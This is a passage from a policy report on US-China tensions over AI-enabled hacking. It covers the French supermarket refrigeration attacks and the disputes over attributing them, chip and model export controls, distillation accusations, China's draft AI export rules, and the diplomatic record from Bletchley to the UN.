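Beijing makes similar charges against Washington. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from staff phones. The ministry said the NSA later used stolen logins to probe the centre's network and, from August 2023, deployed 42 attack tools there. It also said the attackers were trying to reach a precise timing system, and that disrupting the centre could affect communications, finance,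 power supplies and space launches. The American embassy did not directly address the accusation and called China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

China's computer emergency response team published a technical analysis that included one tool closely resembling a toolkit that researchers attribute to the NSA. But that toolkit leaked in 2017, so other hackers could have copied it, and outsiders could not examine the affected machines. The broader charge that the NSA hacks Chinese targets is much better documented. Files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe an operation inside the servers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

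In both the time centre and Volt Typhoon accusations, the accused state allegedly gained access to a service essential to the other country, and nobody reported that the attackers had switched it off. Each government sees the other's intrusions as preparation for war and denies or avoids discussing its own.

China's concerns about hacking now extend to American AI models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone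 had used either model against China.

Chen's fear of AI-assisted hacking closely resembles Western fears. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that frontier AI could change cyber operations within months. But hacking was only one of six risks Chen listed. His first was threats to China's political system and ideology, including the use of AI to spread rumours. He also criticised American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and did not mention China's own offensive operations. His article is good evidence that a senior Chinese official takes AI-assisted hacking seriously, but not that Beijing would accept an American account of the problem.

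### The French supermarket attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration systems at about 700 French food businesses, mostly supermarkets. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. At least 15 fires broke out, and the businesses lost food worth tens of millions of euros. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the hackers also hit several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called "moderate effects".

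France blamed Iran on 9 November. Its intelligence and cyber agencies named Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and prosecutors asked for international arrest warrants. Iran denied involvement. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* reports that the Iranian foreign ministry said such accusations served only American and Israeli interests, and that France was blaming outsiders for its own poor management of infrastructure.

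Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the case to China. "That was a Chinese model", he told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, adding that Iranians with a Chinese model were probably "the worst of all worlds". He did not name the model, and he put the number of stores at 150. McMahon (2026) wrote in *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* that the claim had not yet been independently substantiated. Bessent was due to discuss AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen within days, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

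In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Huaqiao University professor Hu Qimu objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence, and suggested that Washington wanted another pretext for holding back Chinese AI. China's foreign ministry had taken a similar position on 8 October, before the attacks, when Reuters asked about hackers using Chinese AI. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes cyberattacks but also opposes spreading disinformation for political purposes.

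The argument mixed up three questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What could answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack? | Servers, tools and habits that match earlier operations | France named an Iranian unit and published some of its reasons, which Iran rejects |
| Whose AI model did the attackers use, if any? | A provider's records, or traces of the model on a seized computer | Bessent's statement, without a model's name or technical evidence |
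| Who is responsible for a model that anyone can download? | An agreed rule about what developers and governments owe before release | Washington and Beijing have agreed on no such rule |

The evidence against Iran is fairly strong. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises*, the attackers had also used their servers to scout the kind of industrial equipment that the Shahid Kaveh unit usually targets. A channel associated with the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers. *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks before France announced it. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached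 theirs.

The evidence that the attackers used a Chinese model is much weaker. Bessent may have seen intelligence that he could not publish, but the attackers did not obviously need AI. Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* reports that Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told French senators that the attackers had exploited basic failings such as weak passwords and equipment connected directly to the internet. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, citing Ars Technica, says that the hackers used a Chinese-made scanning tool to look for refrigeration units. That would connect the attack to China without showing that the hackers used a Chinese AI model.

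Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* describes how researchers at the security company Claroty used Claude, an American model, to take full control of a refrigeration controller in a laboratory for about six dollars. The researchers told Claude about security flaws that were already public and had to correct it when it pursued a wrong lead. The article stresses that the test is not evidence that the real attackers used AI, and Strubel says that the attackers did not use those flaws.

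Even if Bessent was right about the model, China would not automatically share the blame. If it did, the United States would also share the blame for GTG-1002, whose operators used Claude. International law generally holds a state responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its control, and nobody has alleged that Beijing directed the attack on France. In 2015, a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. That might apply to a server in Shanghai, but it is a poor fit for a model that someone has downloaded and is running on a computer in Tehran.

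The better argument for Chinese responsibility is about the decision to release a model. Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have done so. Bessent complained that Chinese models lack "guardrails". China already requires security reviews of public-facing AI services before launch, so Beijing has some opportunity to require tests of hacking ability. But American developers also publish open-weight models, so a rule on pre-release testing would have to bind both countries. Such a rule also would not stop supermarkets from leaving their freezers accessible from the internet.

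The experts had little to dispute on that last point. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, the MSS had published its own article on the French attacks. It recommended using strong passwords, reducing industrial equipment's exposure to outside networks and switching off unnecessary remote access. These measures would have addressed the failings Strubel described.

### Why AI makes attribution harder

Investigators usually identify hackers by habits such as reusing a server, writing code in a recognisable style, repeating spelling mistakes or working office hours in one time zone. AI can remove many of these clues, because an agent works at any hour, writes fluently in any language and can produce new code for each target. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI told Infosecurity Magazine that Chinese hackers have used language models to create disposable systems for controlling the computers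 they break into. Unrelated groups that use widely shared tools such as Artex also leave the same technical signature.

AI also makes false clues easier to plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators initially think Iran and one other country equally likely to have carried out an attack, and then find Farsi on a server. If Iranian hackers leave such traces 60% of the time and the other country's hackers do so 5% of the time, the chance that Iran did it rises from 50% to 92%. If AI helps the other country's hackers plant convincing Farsi 30% of the time, the same discovery raises the chance to only 67%. A clue that is harder to fake, such as a server Iranian hackers used months earlier, then becomes much more important. If that clue is independent of the first and ten times as likely to appear when Iran is guilty, it raises the chance to 95%.

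Identifying the AI model used in an attack is a separate problem. A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask it to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product, and it identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case shows why "Chinese hackers" need not mean the Chinese state. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a record of their requests. The Israeli company that investigated the intrusion in Taiwan could not determine which model the agents used.

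Users of closed models can also be hard to identify. TrendAI found a suspected Chinese group using Claude through resellers' relay services, which put another company between the user and Anthropic. TrendAI had only low confidence in linking the activity to a particular group.

Lee describes an older operation that investigators could follow more easily. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning platform. The department said that a Chinese contractor group had run QScan since 2018 and that the group's clients included the MSS and the Chinese military. QScan's machines all reported to central domains, which American authorities could trace and seize. Attackers who run separate agents with local models may not need a central service of that kind.

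Attribution is still possible despite AI. France needed only four weeks, and the clues it published were mostly traditional. A larger problem between rivals is that the best evidence is often secret. If a government reveals that it read a message on the hackers' server, the hackers will abandon the server, but if it withholds the message, the accused government can say there is no proof, as Chinese commentators did in reply to Bessent. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort advises separating what investigators observed in a particular operation from assumptions about what the Chinese state can do with AI, which politicians on both sides often fail to do.

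### Are talks naive or necessary?

American sceptics can argue that China made a clear promise in 2015, kept it for a couple of years at best and then went back to stealing. They can add that the hostile activity continues during diplomacy. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September 2026, as the two governments prepared to discuss AI safety, US agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation from American models. Chinese sceptics can answer that the NSA hacks China while Washington presents itself as a victim, and that Bessent made an unproven accusation days before negotiating.

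Supporters of talks can argue from the same facts that two governments with hackers inside each other's networks have more reason than most to explain an accident quickly. If the Wall Street Journal's account of the Geneva meeting is right, American officials learned something there about China's motives that they would not have heard in public, where Beijing denied everything.

Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic has reported hackers using its own model, Claude. Despite the accusation, Bessent said in the same interview that Washington did not want to break ties with China and only needed to reduce the risks.

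Sceptics are right to distrust promises of restraint that nobody can check. The 2015 US-China cyber agreement asked China to give up something valuable, defined the offence by its purpose and offered no way to settle disputes about the facts. It may still have reduced hacking for a while, though much of any reduction was probably due to the threat of sanctions. Hacking alone doesn't show that talks are pointless, because the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout their arms negotiations. But each side should expect the other's intelligence services to use whatever their government learns in meetings.

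The same caution now affects unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. The security company Proofpoint reports that a China-aligned group it calls TA419 has tried since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Infosecurity Magazine describes the aim as learning about AI development. Track II dialogues draw on the same kinds of institutions, though the magazine does not say whether any of the targets took part in one. Participants routinely email invitations and draft papers to people they barely know, and phishing messages often look similar. A stolen password could also expose what Chinese colleagues said in confidence at a meeting and what an American participant told officials in Washington afterward.

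## What has each country restricted on its own?

Both governments have restricted AI without first trusting each other. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022 and, in June 2026, briefly blocked foreigners from using two American models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, and several Chinese developers have released models with weaker hacking abilities or without publishing the weights. A few of these measures keep attack tools away from criminals, which an agreement would also try to do. Most of the others protect one country's lead over the other, and some make an agreement harder to reach.

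### Chips and rented computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The US government began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 but has changed its mind several times about how strict to be. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the controls to many more countries and to model parameters, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, but not the Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer and Nvidia's best. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the terms included a government review of customers, an inspection of each chip in the United States and a 25% duty. Officials apparently thought that selling China older chips could slow its efforts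 to make its own.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need one for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes.

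"Large amounts" means more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 750 chips complete roughly 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer just under the limit would need about two years to repeat one of those runs.

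That could slow the training of the next Chinese frontier model and delay its hacking ability, but it does almost nothing to stop a gang that downloads GLM-5.3.

The chip controls also complicate the talks. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. The Treasury also led the trade negotiations that led to the AI talks, so Chinese officials who come to discuss shared risks meet with a department that helped write the newest chip controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) notes that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

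### Access to American models

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview achieved more of what an agreement would. It kept a powerful attack tool from nearly everyone, which also made Chinese hospitals and power companies safer. But none of the defenders chosen for access was Chinese, so a bank in Shanghai benefits from their work only if they fix software that the bank also uses.

The government went further in June 2026. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later lifted the restrictions. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government describes the measure as an export-control order and had listed it as withdrawn by 6 July.

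The order covered British, Japanese and Chinese users, but it probably changed less for the Chinese users. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users anyway. Many Chinese researchers reach the models through overseas proxies. Chinese authorities long tolerated this, but more recently they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance.

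MacCarthy calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing regime, although the June executive order on AI rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Anthropic case suggests that export law can have much the same effect as a compulsory licence, at least for a few weeks.

Washington is also considering limits on the use of Chinese models in the United States. The Defense Department and some other agencies already ban them from government systems, and Singh reports that Chinese developers fear a wider ban on open-weight models. MacCarthy expects a wider ban to be costly because American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. A ban might protect those companies from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a hacker in a third country from using them.

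### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account on average, which would not stand out among ordinary customers. Anthropic also argued that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. It competes with all three companies, and the number of accounts doesn't show how much their models improved.

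American officials took up the complaint. According to MacCarthy, the State Department told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists possible American sanctions among the Chinese industry's worries. Depending on their terms, sanctions could make even joint model testing with a Chinese developer legally risky for an American laboratory.

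Some measures against distillation would also help with shared risks. A company that checks customers' identities more carefully will also catch more criminals. The dispute makes joint testing look more dangerous, because testers also send a model many requests and keep the answers. But testing involves far fewer exchanges. AISI's full set of separate hacking problems takes 350 runs, and even at 100 exchanges per run, the total is 35,000, about 0.2% of the number Anthropic alleged. A small quantity could still matter, because a record of a successful attack may teach a rival more than an ordinary answer.

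### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

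The ministries took comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still describes the rules as a proposal. The law firm posted this on 3 December but seems to have written it during the consultation, so it is weak evidence of the draft's current status. Exporters must register any transfer of a listed technology before making it, and this part of the rules took effect at once.

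The table covers the parts most relevant to hacking. It draws mainly on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by Akin, another law firm.

| Treatment in the draft | Technologies and uses |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
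| Licence | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above set benchmarks; weights and source code of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Automatic licence or similar relief | Open-source release of a technology that would otherwise need a licence; running such a model on the company's own cloud abroad |
| No export control | Technology that is already public; use of a licensed-category model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests |

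The ministries would ban tools built for attack and license tools that find flaws, which both attackers and defenders use. This is about as sensible a line as they could draw, given that the two categories overlap.

The stated reasons of China's commerce ministry resemble American ones. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in Global Times, reports the ministry's warning that non-state actors could use the banned technologies to threaten everyone's security. Bessent gave almost the same reason for the talks. In answers to journalists that ITHome published in full, the ministry also denied that the rules target any country and called for dialogue on equal terms about AI that spreads or escapes control.

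The draft rules have large gaps as a barrier to hackers. A foreign criminal could still send requests to a restricted model through an API, and only the provider's own safeguards could stop them. Artex and GLM-5.3 are already public, so the rules would not cover them. If a developer illegally published a banned tool, other people's copies might also count as public and so be exempt.

The size thresholds, at least 10^26 training operations or at least two trillion parameters, are a poor guide to hacking ability. ChinaTalk finds no released Chinese model above the first threshold and only four above the second. None of the four comes from DeepSeek or Z.ai, which made the two leading open-weight models in AISI's hacking comparison. Their models might still need a licence under a separate test, which covers any model in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or another measure.

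ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The draft could therefore speed up the spread of powerful models for a few months.

### What Chinese developers changed

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest Qwen model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but first reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Anthropic tried something similar on a larger scale with Project Glasswing.

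It is hard to say how much of this was about safety. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models would soon be good enough at hacking to do real harm. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, because customers who cannot download a model have to pay to use it. The draft rules may have influenced all three companies, but they don't explain Alibaba's choice very well, since they would make approval easy for open-source releases.

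Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of the reductions. A good test would compare scores before and after, then check whether further training restores the lost ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version of a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the new one solves 15%. The tester then trains the new version for a few days on public material about hacking. A recovery to 35% would mean the reduction only slightly hinders attackers, while a score near 20% would mean it provides some lasting protection. CAISI could run this test without anyone's permission if the developer published the weights.

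How the developer reduced the model's offensive ability also matters. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on attacks from the training data is cost-effective but imperfect. The ability to carry out an attack should be harder to restore in a model that never learned the method than in one trained to refuse after learning it. But a model that writes good code already has many of the skills needed for attacks. The companies also say that defensive ability improved as offensive ability fell, which is plausible for writing patches or spotting intrusions but less so for finding flaws.

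### Is safety a cover for containment?

Beijing has long said that Washington uses security as an excuse to hold China back. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that the commerce ministry accused the Biden administration of overstretching national security and misusing export controls. In May 2025, the ministry responded to American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world by saying the United States was abusing export controls to "restrain and suppress China", according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

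The chip controls fit this suspicion fairly well. American officials openly want technological dominance, and the controls do little about criminals. A 25% duty on the H200 raises money without making the chip safer. The guidance on Huawei is even harder to explain as a safety measure, because it discouraged other countries from buying a Chinese product.

Containing China is a poor explanation for the limits on models. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from most Americans, and the June order shut out allies. If containment had been the only aim, a narrower order would have been enough. The motives for restricting distillation are mixed, because American companies have both profits and safeguards to protect.

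The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* says China's draft export controls cover solar technology as well as chip design and large computing clusters, which it argues carry no risk of misuse. It concludes that Beijing wants the power to slow exports whenever it chooses. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 makes a similar point but approves, describing the draft as leverage to match American controls on chips. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* replies that many countries control advanced technology and that China is following common practice, which is true, though American officials say the same about their own controls.

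Both governments use the same label for protective and competitive measures. Beijing is right that American policy aims partly to keep China behind. But the American worry about hacking is also real, since China's own commerce ministry describes the same danger.

### Do talks buy China time?

Americans suspect that Beijing talks about safety to gain time or information. The strongest evidence about gaining time comes from Trump. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, ETV Bharat reports. If so, good relations gave Chinese companies some extra months of access.

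Talks do not seem to have stopped either side from adding controls. The United States issued the November rule during its diplomacy with China. China published its draft the month after agreeing to the SI Dialogue, and required registration immediately. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National (*China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, 2026) that Beijing was going "full steam ahead" despite the trade truce, and that an American response was only a matter of time.

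A Chinese developer that wants to learn about American models has better sources than a diplomatic meeting. It can read published research or, if Anthropic is right, query the models through thousands of accounts. The worry that talks would leak information is more reasonable for joint tests of hacking, but Washington can leave those out of the talks.

### What restraint in parallel could achieve

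If both governments limit AI models capable of cyberattacks for their own reasons, they may get some of the benefits of an agreement without signing one. Whether this lasts depends on what each government believes about the other.

Suppose that closing its best hacking model prevents 10 units of damage from criminals in a country if its rival does the same. If the rival publishes a similar model, criminals use that one, and closing the first model prevents only 3 units. The country also loses 4 units in customers and influence by closing its model. Overall, it gains 6 if the rival holds back too and loses 1 if the rival doesn't. Holding back therefore makes sense if the chance that the rival will do so is above one in seven. If the loss in customers and influence is 8 instead, the chance has to be above five in seven.

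These numbers are invented, but China probably has more to lose. Open weights helped its developers win trust and users abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. Beijing may therefore need more confidence in American restraint than Washington needs in Chinese restraint, but American restraint is harder to observe.

| Sign of restraint | What Washington can see of China | What Beijing can see of the United States |
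|---|---|---|
| Whether developers publish weights | Every public release | Every public release |
| What the strongest models can do | Much, when the weights are public | Little, because the strongest models are closed |
| How closed models answer customers | Some, through the APIs that the draft leaves open | Some, through proxies that American companies forbid |
| The government's rules | The draft, but not the export registrations | Chip rules, but not the framework for testing models |
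| Which models hackers use | Reports from victims and security companies | Reports from victims and security companies |

Restraint can also limit what a rival can learn. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its best model, so CAISI can only send requests and study the answers, and Alibaba can monitor those requests. If every Chinese developer did the same, criminals would have less to work with, but the US government would lose its best view of Chinese progress and might then find the restraint hard to distinguish from secrecy.

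Neither country can observe the other's secret use of AI models. A rule against public release still lets government hackers use a model, and it increases their advantage because fewer defenders have seen what the model can do. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A model built only for the security services might never trigger them. In the US, the NSA can see a new model before most defenders do. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats hacking ability in its models as a strategic asset. If he is right, Chinese export controls could keep such models from criminals while reserving them for the state.

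Restraint also comes too late for models that are already public. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3 or the DeepSeek models that hackers favour, and neither country has rules for doing so. Holding back the next generation helps only to the extent that the current one becomes less useful to attackers. That may happen quickly for well-defended targets, as owners fix the flaws that current models can find. But GLM-5.3 could remain good enough for years against networks with default passwords and equipment that nobody updates.

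## What did the Bletchley Declaration lead to?

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, was the first text on frontier AI that both the United States and China endorsed. When a country restrains itself, its rival has to guess why, but a shared text at least lets each government know which reasons the other accepts in public. The two countries have agreed on few summit texts since then, but their scientists have kept meeting.

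### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. The document lists them as "represented" and has no signatures, so a government said to have "signed" it only allowed itself to be listed.

The governments agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They expected the danger to come from misuse and from models that do not act as intended, and they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. More than two years before Mythos Preview, the United States and China had therefore both publicly accepted that AI-assisted hacking was a serious danger.

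The declaration asks much less about what to do.

| Who should act | What the declaration asks of them | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing frontier AI | Test their systems, and be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous abilities | Which tests to run, and whether anyone outside sees the results |
| Each government | Write its own policies based on risk, and build up testing tools and public expertise | What the policies must contain |
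| Governments together | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and meet again in 2024 | Who takes part, who pays and what happens if someone stops |

The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and the governments recognise that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances". It directs its request for openness mainly at companies, and the governments do not promise to be open with each other.

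The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military use, verification or any duty to inform another government. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing could keep quiet about it without breaching the declaration. Washington could also keep quiet if an American model did unexpectedly well on a hacking test, or if the NSA used that model against China.

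### The dispute over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley summit against the wishes of some of his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work on AI with its allies. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

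China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke on the summit's first day. He said all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI, and he called for sharing the technology on open-source terms. British ministers had already suggested that China might not join some sessions among "like-minded" countries.

One such session, on the second day, dealt with testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement on the session, lists ten countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China. The ten companies it lists are all American or European, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

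This compromise answered part of Truss's objection. China joined the general statement about risk, while the practical work on testing stayed with American allies and partners. The same ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later, and most of them later founded the network of AI safety institutes. China was therefore outside the testing work from the start, before anyone had found out whether limited cooperation was possible.

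### Why both countries could accept it

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the declaration requires no transparency, so it cannot require more than either government can tolerate. It was also easy to follow. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety two days before the summit, and China's rules on generative AI had taken effect in August, so each government could say that it was already doing what the declaration called for.

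The United States could also point to the declaration's passages on company testing and a "pro-innovation" approach, and China to those on inclusion and helping developing countries build their own AI, which matched the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced in October.

Leaving out military AI probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that about a third of the countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, agreed on how to govern AI in warfare, but the United States and China did not join them. The two countries can agree on the subject, though, since both endorsed a short call for responsible military AI at The Hague in February 2023. That text demanded about as little as the Bletchley one, which suggests that vagueness matters at least as much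 as the topic. Some governments in A Coruña also hesitated because of tensions between the United States and Europe that had little to do with AI.

### Later summits and resolutions

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
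| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | Let it pass without a vote | Proposed it |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Endorsed it |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
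| February 2026 | UN appointment of the panel's members | Voted against | Supported the panel |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |

At the Seoul summit, leaders met online without China. South Korean officials said that China would attend the ministers' meeting the next day, but it did not endorse the statement that 27 other countries and the European Union issued there. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), did join 15 other developers in promising to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Z.ai and several Western signatories had not published frameworks by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

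The two countries reversed positions at the Paris summit. China and dozens of other countries endorsed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and against working on AI with authoritarian regimes, which many listeners took to mean China. The British government objected that the statement did not go far enough on global governance and national security.

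Both countries returned in New Delhi a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the declaration, while the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries. The text is even less demanding than the Bletchley Declaration. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, never uses "risk", and doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons. Its security section recommends industry-led measures and a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the technology, and that some left with mixed feelings.

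In New Delhi, the United States and China again supported the same text, but it contained much less than the Bletchley Declaration, which at least named the dangers of frontier AI. Their joint support therefore did not restore the agreement reached at Bletchley.

### The United Nations

In 2024, the United States and China each accepted the other's draft UN resolution on AI. The American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, passed without a vote in March (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was among its 123 co-sponsors (DW, 2024, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*). The resolution explicitly covered only non-military AI.

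China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), also passed without a vote, on 1 July. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computers to use AI. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports over 140 co-sponsors. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists the first of them. The United States was not in that group, but American diplomats said afterwards that they had worked on the text in good faith.

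A resolution passes without a vote when no country asks for one, which shows only that no country objected strongly enough to ask. In the next UN decision, in August 2025, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text and was the only country to vote against it, so it was willing to oppose a text alone when it objected strongly enough.

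Less than six months later, the American representative asked for a vote on the members of the UN's AI panel and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

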